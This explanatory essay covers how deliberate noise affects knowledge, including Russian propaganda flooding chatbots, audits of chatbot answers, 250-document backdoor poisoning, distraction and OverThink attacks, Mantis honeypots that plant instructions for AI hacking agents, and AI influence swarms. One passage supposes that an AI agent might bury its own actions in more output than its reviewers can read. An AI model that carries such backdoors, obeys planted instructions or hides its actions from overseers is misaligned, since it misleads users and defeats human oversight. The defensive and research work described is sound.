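**Crowd-written notes** are the best-measured form of checking. On X, volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimated that reposts fell by about 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting had already happened before the note arrived. The notes do very little harm to honest users, apart from the occasional wrong one. But volunteers have to agree on each note separately, and a flood of new posts gives them more to check while the earlier ones are still spreading.

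## How noise affects AI systems, and how they make it

People who can't read everything in a channel increasingly have an AI system read it for them. The system reads much faster than a person but can misjudge which text to trust.

False material can reach a language model through training or live search. In training, developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. Anything false that the model absorbs stays in the weights until further training changes them. In live search, which many chatbots use, the chatbot sends a question to a search engine, reads some of the pages that come back and writes an answer from them. A false page can affect these answers within hours of publication, but only while the search engine keeps returning it.

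When an AI system's answer repeats a false claim and links to a page that makes it, the claim probably came through live search. Without a link, it could have come from either live search or training data.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. It is now known as the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by developers who removed these sites from their model's training data, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and many researchers concluded that they were meant for software. They call this tactic of flooding the web with text for language models to absorb "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, had told Russian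 officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that this was already happening. They work for NewsGuard, which rates news sites, and they tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. They presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. NewsGuard classified 34% of the 450 answers as repeating the claim, 48% as debunking it and 18% as giving no real response. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, adds that 56 answers linked to Pravda stories.

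Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate a few weeks later. They gave each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

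Different prompts don't explain the whole gap. NewsGuard's five prompts produced 160 of the 416 answers, so even if all 21 bad answers had come from them, the rate for those prompts would have been 13%. The two groups also tested different sets of chatbots and judged the answers by different rules.

None of the 34 citations came from the three broad prompts. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were running into data voids, subjects on which little reliable text exists. Suppose a chatbot reads ten random pages from the search results. If there are 500 reliable articles on a subject and 50 copies of a false one, it will read about nine reliable articles. If there are only two reliable articles and the same 50 copies, it has a 35% chance of reading at least one of the reliable ones. Real search engines improve these odds by favouring reputable sites, but only if reliable articles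 on the subject exist.

The finding counts against the idea that Pravda has changed what models learn in training. It is weaker evidence against deliberate flooding, because a flood aimed at live search would succeed in exactly these voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk and doesn't seem to pick subjects that others neglect. This suggests that Pravda fills the voids more by chance than by design, though it benefits either way.

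Only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda page used it to support the claim. About a third of the rest presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which still gives it more credibility than it deserves.

### Newer audits

Five further audits in 2026 produced rates that look contradictory until one compares the questions.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard on 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots challenged the claims more often than the first page of ordinary search results did, although the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse. The British think tank Demos used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian site, as the study's co-author explains in Miller's *AI Manipulation*. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids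 to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to write 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, then put them to five leading models.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
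| NewsGuard, 2025 | Pravda claims, two of three wordings loaded | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Pravda claims, mostly obscure | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Miller, 2026 | Claims from one Russian site | 3,000 | 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| NPR, 2026 | Recent state falsehoods | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk it clearly |
| GDI, 2026 | Data voids only | 256 | 70–71% repeated it, with or without a caveat |
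| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Propaganda and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched the propaganda |

Greene and Shapiro's audit is the best guide to what someone asking about the war will usually see, because it is by far the largest and its questions weren't hand-picked. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

The fifth audit, *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, counted citations. It reports that major AI platforms cited propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. Earlier, Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers. That share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for manipulative ones, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. A chatbot may cite a Russian ministry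 to contradict it, so these figures are weak evidence of how often readers are misled.

GDI's high figure includes answers that repeated a claim without presenting it as true. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral Large said yes in some runs and in another said there was no evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 reported the Russian ministry's claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's yes and Claude's answer both count as repeating the claim, though only Mistral's would mislead a careful reader. Across all questions, about 20% of Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's presented the claim as true. GDI asked the Volnoye question eight times, and if it did the same with the others, the 128 answers from each model cover only about 16 questions.

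Flooding a data void sometimes works. Few people ask about Volnoye, but those who do may live nearby or have a relative there, and they have no other quick way to check.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not stop an AI system from repeating their claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included them fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if other sites had already copied the claim. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents one such path, through Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda pages. Reliable text may help more. NPR describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models' answers improved greatly once fact-checking articles entered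 the training data.

Training data also has voids, which can cover a whole language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which catalogues 118 million articles from state media, found that these outlets supply up to 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur. NPR also cites a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. This is probably the best evidence that a state can shift what models learn. That influence comes from decades of controlling the press at home, which the Pravda network can't reproduce abroad by publishing a few million articles.

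### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker with a narrower aim needs far less text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few malicious documents in the training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. The test used a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish.

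In one study, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. A hundred documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

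The trigger phrase in this result had no competition, because clean documents don't contain it and so can't teach the model a different response. A propaganda flood has to compete with everything else that people have written on the subject. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could make a model repeat a false claim about a war, and their result is not evidence that propaganda floods work.

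The developers' own training data creates noise that helps hide the poisoned documents. If its documents were as long as the average poisoned one, the largest training set would hold about 155 million of them. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 clean documents for inspection, alongside at most 250 poisoned ones. The model also behaves normally in tests unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

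These findings have limits. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, and the largest model in the experiment is small by current standards. Producing gibberish is also simpler than writing subtly flawed code, so more complex backdoors may need more documents.

### Irrelevant and conflicting text

Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when it isn't false. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. Across all the kinds of irrelevant sentence they tried, no model consistently solved more than 18% of the problems it could solve without the added sentence.

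The position of the useful document also affects accuracy. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered correctly about 76% of the time when that document came first and 54% when it was in the middle. It scored 56% with no documents, so 19 useless documents could cancel out the benefit of having the right one.

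Irrelevant documents distracted language models more when they resembled useful ones, much as decoys work better when they resemble the real target. Florin Cuconasu and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* (2024) that documents on the right subject but without the answer lowered accuracy, while documents chosen at random did little harm and sometimes helped. Someone who wanted to confuse such a model would therefore gain little from adding unrelated text.

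Conflicting documents are harder still. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), Han Wang and colleagues combined ambiguous questions with a mix of correct, false and irrelevant documents. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, got at most about a third of the answers exactly right. Accuracy improved on related tests when a separate copy of the model read each document and the copies then debated their answers. Separate reading keeps one document from affecting how the model interprets another, but the copies could still settle on a false answer if most of the documents were false.

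Noise can make a model waste computation as well as mislead it. Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their operators pay for every word. In *OverThink* (2025), Abhinav Kumar and colleagues placed decoy problems in text that these models read. The models produced up to 46 times as much reasoning, usually without any visible change in the answer, so a user might notice only the delay.

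All of these models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer of the same mistakes. The pattern matters more than the percentages. Plausible but useless text does the most damage, and reading extra text takes computation even when the answer is right.

### When several feeds agree

Armies now use software, such as Ukraine's Delta and the American Maven Smart System, that combines drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts and soldiers' reports on one map. Combining feeds should expose decoys that fool only one kind of sensor. A commander who sees three feeds agree will be more confident, but that confidence is justified only if the feeds fail independently.

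Suppose there is a 10% chance that a launcher is hidden in a wood. Each feed reports a launcher 80% of the time if one is there and 10% of the time if not. If the errors are independent and there is no launcher, the chance that three feeds all report one is one in a thousand. Also suppose that, when there is no launcher, there is a 5% chance that an enemy has arranged false evidence in every feed by building a good decoy and sending matching radio messages.

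| What the commander sees | Chance that the launcher is there |
| --- | --- |
| One feed reports it | 47% |
| Three feeds report it, with independent errors | 98% |
| Three feeds report it, and one forger may control all three | 53% |
| Four feeds report it, and one forger may control all four | 48% |
| Three such feeds report it, and so does a fourth that the forger can't reach | 90% |

A small chance that one forger controls all the feeds lowers the commander's confidence that a launcher is real from near certainty to about 50%. Adding a fourth feed that the forger also controls lowers it slightly further, because a real launcher is sometimes missed by one of the feeds, whereas the forger makes sure that they all agree. One feed that the forger can't reach is more useful to the commander than any number of feeds under the forger's control.

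In 1944, Germany made the mistake of treating coordinated reports as independent confirmation. British intelligence controlled virtually all the German agents in Britain. Their reports about an army preparing to land at Calais agreed with one another and with the radio traffic of that largely fictitious army because the same planners had arranged all of it.

Software can repeat the error faster. A system that treats the Pravda network's 190 sites as independent sources is in effect counting one source 190 times. Claude avoided this in its answer about Volnoye by tracing every report back to the same ministry. Giving each feed its own AI model helps less than one might expect, because models share training data and methods. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both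 wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match about 33% of the time.

There is no public data on how often real fusion systems fail this way. Based on the arithmetic, they should probably at least show a commander where each report originated, because a commander who sees only one symbol on a map can't judge whether the feeds behind it are independent.

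### Mazes for crawlers

Noise can also protect people from AI. Developers gather training text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but some ignore the request. Heavy crawling can slow a small site down.

Some website owners respond to crawlers with mazes of linked pages. Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025, generates an endless series of slow-loading pages of nonsense, each with links to more. Two months later Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, introduced AI Labyrinth, which adds links that people don't see but crawlers follow. These links lead to pages of accurate scientific text unrelated to the site. A visitor who goes several links deep is almost certainly a program, so the maze also works as an alarm, much as decoy files do.

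A maze wastes less of a crawler's time than it seems to. Fetching 9,000 useless pages that take ten seconds each would take 25 hours on one connection, but a large crawler can open a thousand connections at once and finish in 90 seconds. Its operator can also cap the number of pages it takes from any site. The crawler's operator then loses mostly bandwidth and storage, while the website's owner pays to serve the pages. Developers can also easily filter nonsense text out of training data. Good independent measurements of mazes are scarce, so it would be unwise to rely on their makers' claims about how much they deter crawlers.

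Detecting a crawler is probably more useful than slowing it down, because the site's owner can then block it. The maker of Nepenthes warned that it also traps search engines' crawlers, so a site that uses it may disappear from search results.

Successful defences could make data voids larger if newspapers keep crawlers out while propaganda sites let them in. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared how often AI systems cite a country's outlets with how much traffic those outlets receive. Across 16 countries, the systems cited state-controlled media in proportion to their traffic, but cited matched commercial outlets at only 0.61 times the rate their traffic would predict. Blocked crawlers may be one reason, though paywalls could have the same effect. A second dataset in the paper showed no clear excess of state media.

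### False systems for AI intruders

Decoys have done better in tests against AI agents that break into computers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, describes Mantis, a defence that sets up fake services that look easy to break into. Once an agent enters one, text planted there either diverts it from its task or leads it through an endless tree of fake folders. Mantis defeated the attack more than 95% of the time.

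An AI intruder is vulnerable to planted instructions because it reads instructions and data through the same channel. A person who finds a note saying "look in the next folder" can wonder who wrote it, but the agents in these tests often complied. Newer models resist planted instructions better, so the 95% may not hold. The endless folders should stay effective for longer, since they work by using up the agent's budget, whether or not it obeys planted instructions. But an agent that learned to recognise them would leave, as a crawler does when it reaches its page limit.

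Defenders also have to know when an intruder is an AI. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of the research group Palisade left a deliberately weak server on the internet, tested visitors with planted text and timed their replies. In three months they recorded about eight million hacking attempts and only eight possible AI agents. With so few real cases, a test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in 100,000 would have produced about 80 false alarms. AI intruders are surely more common now, which makes each alarm more likely to be right.

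### Swarms

AI can also produce the noise. In the Science policy article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues (2026) argue that the next influence campaigns will use swarms. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their wording, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and work across several platforms.

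Older influence campaigns were limited by how much their human operators could do. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm of AI agents could try thousands of messages, keep those that work, and join a community months before trying to influence it.

The article's main concern is false agreement. People judge a view partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a crowd's judgement is reliable only if its members think independently. A hundred accounts run by one operator are not independent, just as the launcher feeds controlled by one forger are not. Schroeder and colleagues add that an operator may even want to be caught, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to distrust the real ones.

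The article calls these harms conditional and acknowledges that people may respond by relying more on outlets they trust. It is less cautious about the Pravda network, which it cites as evidence that fabricated stories become fixed in models' weights at the next retraining, although the audits don't establish that. The article doesn't measure a swarm at work, and its value is in describing what to look for. It recommends that platforms search continuously for suspicious coordination and let outsiders audit the results, without having to judge whether each post is true.

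Individual parts of a swarm have had more testing. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models small enough to run on a good home computer could stay in character as invented political personas. He gave four models eight personas, ranging from far left to far right, and had them reply to 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum. They replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had best changed the original poster's mind. Another locally run model scored the resulting 11,520 replies for style, tone and political stance.

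The choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When the personas had to answer a counter-argument, they held to their ideology more strongly and produced more extreme content. No company can switch off a model that runs on someone's own computer, so Olejnik argues that defenders should concentrate on detecting campaigns. The personas' consistency may make this easier, because real people vary more from one conversation to the next.

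The experiment shows that automated production is cheap and feasible. It doesn't show that the replies would persuade anyone, since no person read them. The model that scored them was also a version of one of the four that wrote them. Olejnik didn't have the personas coordinate or try to keep accounts active on a real platform, which are the capabilities that would distinguish a swarm from a very productive troll farm.

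In all of these operations a person chooses the aim, even when agents do most of the work. But agents can also develop behavior that nobody specified. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Ashery, Luca Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for picking the same name for something. The whole population settled on one name without a coordinator, although each agent knew only about its own past encounters. This behavior is harmless and involves no deception. But an AI agent might also, without being told to, bury its own actions in more output than its reviewers can read. Exposing a propaganda operator would not fix that. Whoever trains and supervises the agent would have to.

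## Can noise hide one thing and leave the rest checkable?

A survey method from 1965 shows that deliberate noise can protect one person without making the truth harder for everyone else to find, though critics often assume it can't.

### Answers that convict nobody

People often lie or refuse to answer when asked an embarrassing question. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed using chance to protect them. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its nurses have stolen drugs. Each nurse gets a spinner that stops at "I have stolen drugs" with probability *p* and at "I have never stolen drugs" the rest of the time. The nurse spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether the statement is true. The interviewer hears yes or no but doesn't learn which statement the nurse is answering.

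A yes can come from a thief whose spinner stopped at the confession or from an honest nurse whose spinner stopped at the denial. If π is the share of thieves, the share of yes answers, λ, is

λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)

and rearranging this gives the share of thieves:

π = (λ + *p* − 1) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.75 and 40% of the nurses say yes, π is 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 30%. Among 1,000 nurses, 225 of the 400 yeses would come from the 300 thieves and 175 from the other 700 nurses. A nurse who says yes therefore has a 56% chance of being a thief, which is grounds for suspicion but far from proof.

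This protection requires a larger survey. The table assumes that 30% of the nurses are thieves. Its last column gives the number of interviews needed for the estimate to fall within five percentage points of the truth about two times in three.

| *p* | Chance that a nurse who says yes is a thief | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (an ordinary survey) | 100% | 84 |
| 0.9 | 79% | 140 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 384 |
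| 0.6 | 39% | 2,484 |
| 0.5 | 30% | No number is enough |

At *p* = 0.5, thieves and honest nurses are equally likely to say yes, so the answers contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The larger randomised survey can still be worth paying for, because adding interviews to an ordinary survey doesn't correct for lying. In one of Warner's examples, 60% of people belong to a majority group, and a tenth of the minority falsely claim to belong to it. An ordinary survey then overstates the majority by four points on average, however many people it covers. With 1,000 interviews, the randomised survey's average squared error is more than three times the ordinary survey's if *p* is 0.6, but slightly smaller at 0.7 and about a fifth as large at 0.9. These comparisons assume that people answer as the spinner requires. A nurse who distrusts the procedure may say no whatever the spinner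 shows, and Warner acknowledged that researchers could learn only from experience how often people would cooperate.

The calculation also depends on everyone knowing *p*. Suppose the hospital reported that 40% of its nurses said yes but kept the spinner's odds secret. The share of thieves would be 37.5% if *p* was 0.9 and zero if it was 0.6. If *p* could also be below a half, any share from 60% to 100% would be possible too. Keeping the odds secret would make individual nurses no safer, but it would prevent anyone outside the hospital from working out the total.

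Researchers can use noise that they didn't make. DRZE's *Randomized response*, from a German reference centre for bioethics, describes a survey about doping in which people whose mothers were born between January and April had to answer yes whether or not they had doped. The researchers didn't know the mothers' birthdays, but they knew how common births are in those months. If a third of the mothers were born then and 40% of the participants said yes, the share who had doped would be (0.40 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667, or 10%. The protection fails against anyone who knows when a participant's mother was born. A coach who saw a yes from someone whose mother was born in June would know that the person had admitted to doping.

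### From surveys to the census

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, extends this idea to published data of any kind. Imagine two versions of a database that differ only in one person's records. A method of publishing results is differentially private if, for every set of possible results,

chance with one version ≤ e^ε × chance with the other version + δ

The publisher chooses ε, and δ is a small allowance that can be zero. When both are small, the results are much the same with or without the person's records, so a reader can learn little about that person from them, whatever else the reader knows. Warner's spinner meets this definition with δ = 0. At *p* = 0.75, a thief is three times as likely as an honest nurse to say yes, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

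Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues, in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately* (2009), applied the definition to search logs like the ones that had exposed AOL's users. Their method keeps only a limited number of searches from each person and adds random noise to the count for each query. If the noisy count passes a threshold, it publishes the query and its count with fresh noise. Suppose the noise is less than 30 in either direction 95% of the time, and the threshold is 200. A query that people made 50,000 times will almost certainly appear, with a count that is usually off by less than 0.1%. A query that one person made five times, such as their own name and illness, has less than a one in 500 million chance of appearing.

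Readers of such a log can't see the rare queries but can still see what most people search for. The search engine keeps the complete record, so this method doesn't hide anyone's searches from the company. Warner's spinner does protect people from whoever collects the answers, because it adds the noise before they answer.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census after its staff reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 tables, compared them with commercial data, and correctly identified about 52 million people. The bureau had protected the 2010 data by swapping some households between neighbourhoods, but it kept the swapping rate secret, so researchers could not account for the swaps. For 2020, it published its method and code and left each state's total population exact.

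Many users of the data were unhappy. Alabama sued to stop the change and failed. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the published figures put 14 people in a Chicago census block that consisted of a bend in the river. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that the bureau had exaggerated the danger, because chance alone would produce many of the matches in its reconstruction. The formal guarantee was also loose. The bureau set ε at 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts, which allows the two chances in the definition to differ by a factor of more than 300 million, compared with a factor of three for Warner's spinner.

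The noise matters less for larger places. Suppose the bureau adds an independent error, typically three people, to the count for each block of 20. A single block's count is then off by about 15%. Across 100 blocks the errors partly cancel, so the total for 2,000 people is off by about 30, or 1.5%. The bureau's actual method was more complicated, partly because it couldn't publish negative counts, but the same principle made its figures much more accurate for cities than for single blocks.

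In June 2026 the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise to protect privacy, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. The Census Bureau still has to keep people's answers confidential, and without noise its main alternative is to publish less. Its officials conceded in August that they would be unable to release some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families warns in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that health researchers may lose figures they rely on, such as those in the American Community Survey. Most users will probably be worse off, because they can get a good total by adding up a hundred noisy counts, but not if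 those counts are withheld.

### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

In 1979 the Carter administration chose a plan that would hide nuclear missiles from Soviet targeters while letting Soviet satellites count them. Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to threaten the fixed silos that housed America's land-based missiles, and the Air Force was developing a new one, the MX, with ten warheads. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how 200 missiles would move among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have 22 decoys and its own cluster of 23 shelters, spaced about a mile apart. A huge truck would visit every shelter in the cluster and either deposit the missile, deposit a decoy or simulate a delivery.

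The decoys had to match the weight (about 500,000 pounds), centre of gravity and magnetic field of the missile and its launcher. OTA listed ten kinds of physical evidence that could reveal the missile, including heat, sound, chemical traces and a tilt in the ground around a loaded truck. It judged that a single difference the Air Force had overlooked could expose the whole force, and that the Americans might never learn the Soviets had found it. OTA declined to predict whether the concealment would work until the Air Force had tested full-scale equipment.

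Counting the missiles was easier. Workers would assemble each one slowly in the open, where satellites could see it, and take it to its cluster along a special road. Earth barriers would then close the cluster, so nobody could add or remove a missile without moving a lot of soil. As a further check, the truck would take the missile to the cluster's maintenance building and leave a decoy in every shelter. Crews would clear the soil from the shelter roofs and open two ports in each. Openings in the decoys would line up with the ports, so a satellite could see that no shelter contained a missile. After two days the crews would close the roofs, and the truck would hide the missile again. The whole procedure would take a week. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the ports were probably unnecessary, since the count at the assembly area should reveal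 any extra missiles.

The Soviets would thus have known that one shelter in each group of 23 held a missile, but not which one. To be sure of destroying all 200 missiles, they would have had to attack all 4,600 shelters. OTA assumed that each attacking warhead had an 85% chance of destroying its shelter, so 2,700 warheads would leave about half the shelters and about 100 missiles intact. But OTA thought the Soviets could have 7,000 warheads available by 1990, enough to hit every shelter once and more than half of them twice. Only about 17 missiles would survive. Keeping 100 missiles through an attack of that size would take 8,250 shelters and 360 missiles, and would raise the purchase cost from about $37 billion to more than $50 billion in 1980 dollars.

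President Reagan gave this argument when he dropped the shelters on 2 October 1981. However many the United States built, he said, "the Soviets can build more missiles, more quickly, and just as cheaply." When a reporter suggested that he was really responding to opposition from the Mormon Church and his friend Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada, Reagan denied that Laxalt had persuaded him (Reagan Library transcript, 1981). He put the first MX missiles in existing silos, whose positions the Soviets already knew, and conceded that strengthening the silos would only gain time. A few days later General David Jones, the country's senior military officer, told the Senate he still wasn't convinced that anything except the "shell game" would protect the missiles.

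The plan therefore failed politically over the number of warheads, before anyone could test whether it would hide the missiles. A treaty limiting Soviet warheads would have answered Reagan's objection, but the shelters would have made such a treaty harder to negotiate. OTA pointed out in *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of its report, that the Soviets might build a similar system. They would then have thousands of empty shelters where they could hide extra missiles that American satellites would have trouble finding. The United States had to design its checks assuming it would one day depend on the same checks in the Soviet Union.

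The plan would also have burdened people outside the two governments. Construction could have left thousands of square miles of grazing land unproductive. Mining companies prospect with instruments that measure magnetism, gravity and ground vibrations, which a spy would also measure to find a missile. The Air Force promised that mining could continue up to the shelter fences, but OTA thought it might have to restrict such instruments. GAO wanted the Air Force to tell Congress what new laws the secrecy would require.

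### The Monkey's Paw

The US Army's deception manual calls unwanted side effects like this the Monkey's Paw, after W. W. Jacobs's 1902 story about a charm that grants wishes with terrible consequences. One of its examples is the British campaign against the Italians in East Africa. Early in 1941 General Wavell wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south so that they would move troops away from the north, where he meant to strike. They believed the threat but decided that the south wasn't worth holding, so they pulled back and sent troops north into the path of the real attack. Dudley Clarke, who ran the deception, afterwards taught planners to begin with what they wanted the enemy to do.

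The manual also lists Germany's decoy sites for the V-2, the rocket Germany fired at London and Antwerp. The decoys worked but had consequences the Germans had not expected.

Planners can sometimes foresee the damage and prevent it. When Allied propagandists wanted the Germans to expect a landing that was not coming, they risked setting off an uprising by resistance groups, whom the Germans would then have punished. So they worded their message to give resistance leaders no reason to act, while the Germans still had to work out what it meant.

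Decoy drones are harder to confine because their echoes reach every radar in range. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Many of those later found in fields were Gerberas, Russia's foam decoys. Polish and Dutch fighters shot several drones down, and Warsaw's main airport closed for some hours. The worst damage on the ground was to a house in the village of Wyryki. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that the cause was a missile from a Polish F-16 trying to stop the drones.

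Whether this was a side effect is still disputed. Poland's government called the incursion deliberate. Russia denied aiming at Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent the drones off course. Jamming does divert drones over Ukraine, but so many crossings in one night make a simple accident less likely. If Russia sent the drones on purpose, Polish radar crews were the intended observers, and the decoys had the same effect on them as on Ukrainians.

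### Four questions to ask about noise

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any deliberate noise. Has its maker published the odds, as in Warner's survey? Does it reach only the observer it is meant for? Does it stop when it is no longer needed? And can other people still find out the truth through an independent channel, such as the MX assembly area?

The table applies these questions to three cases from earlier sections.

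| | Foil over Hamburg, 1943 | TrackMeNot | Moscow hashtag flood, 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published odds | No | Only in part | No |
| Reaches only the intended observer | Almost entirely | No | In a sense |
| Ends with the need | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaves an independent channel clean | Yes | Usually | In part |

The British kept the amount of foil secret, which harmed only the Luftwaffe because nobody else needed an accurate count of the echoes on German radar. Published odds matter when other people draw conclusions from the same channel. In peacetime, chaff dropped in military exercises can mislead weather forecasters because it shows up on their radar as rain. If the military announces the time and place of the exercise, forecasters can ignore the false rain, just as Warner's readers can use *p* to correct for the noise.

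Foil also falls to the ground, and it never interfered with what people could see for themselves, so it was about as contained as noise can be. But the four questions measure only the damage that noise does to other people's knowledge. Whether it was right to use the foil is a separate judgement that depends on its purpose, since the same foil protected the crews who set off the Hamburg firestorm.

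TrackMeNot is harder to classify. Anyone can see from its code how it invents searches, but outsiders don't know how many people run it or at what speed, so a researcher can't subtract its output from the totals. The false searches also stay in the log after the user removes the extension. As Korolova and colleagues point out, search engines use these logs to correct spelling and suggest related searches, so other users depend on them too.

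Whether the rest stays checkable may depend on the amount of noise. If 10,000 people each sent 1,000 false searches a day, they would add ten million to the roughly 14 billion that Google handles daily, or less than 0.1%. Hardly anyone would notice, and doctors would still have clinic records to show where an illness was spreading. A million users would add about 7%, which could distort the figures for less common subjects. An obfuscation tool that is harmless while few people use it can therefore become a problem if many do. This is a difficulty for the makers of AdNauseam, who want enough users to spoil advertisers' data.

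Two of the questions make the hashtag flood look less harmful than it was. The flood reached its intended audience, since whoever sent it wanted to confuse anyone looking for news of the protests, but those people were also the ones who needed the channel. Noise aimed at the public can't be defended on the grounds that it reached nobody else. The flood also ended after two days, but by then much of the news it had buried was out of date. A short burst of noise does little harm to a census, but it can make a channel useless for the one afternoon when people need it.

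The strongest point in the flood's favor is that Twitter's default search filtered out about half of the false tweets, but that was the work of Twitter's engineers. Whoever sent the tweets did nothing to keep search usable and would presumably have blocked the filter if they could.

The questions don't clearly settle the case of the drones over Poland, because whether the drones reached only the intended observer depends on what Russia intended. The same problem arises whenever only the maker of the noise knows the facts. A hospital could publish a false *p*, and a government could hide more missiles than it declared. But nurses can test a spinner by spinning it a hundred times, and anyone with the skill could read the Census Bureau's code. Soviet planners would never have trusted America's count of its own missiles, so the Air Force was prepared to dig up 4,600 roofs.
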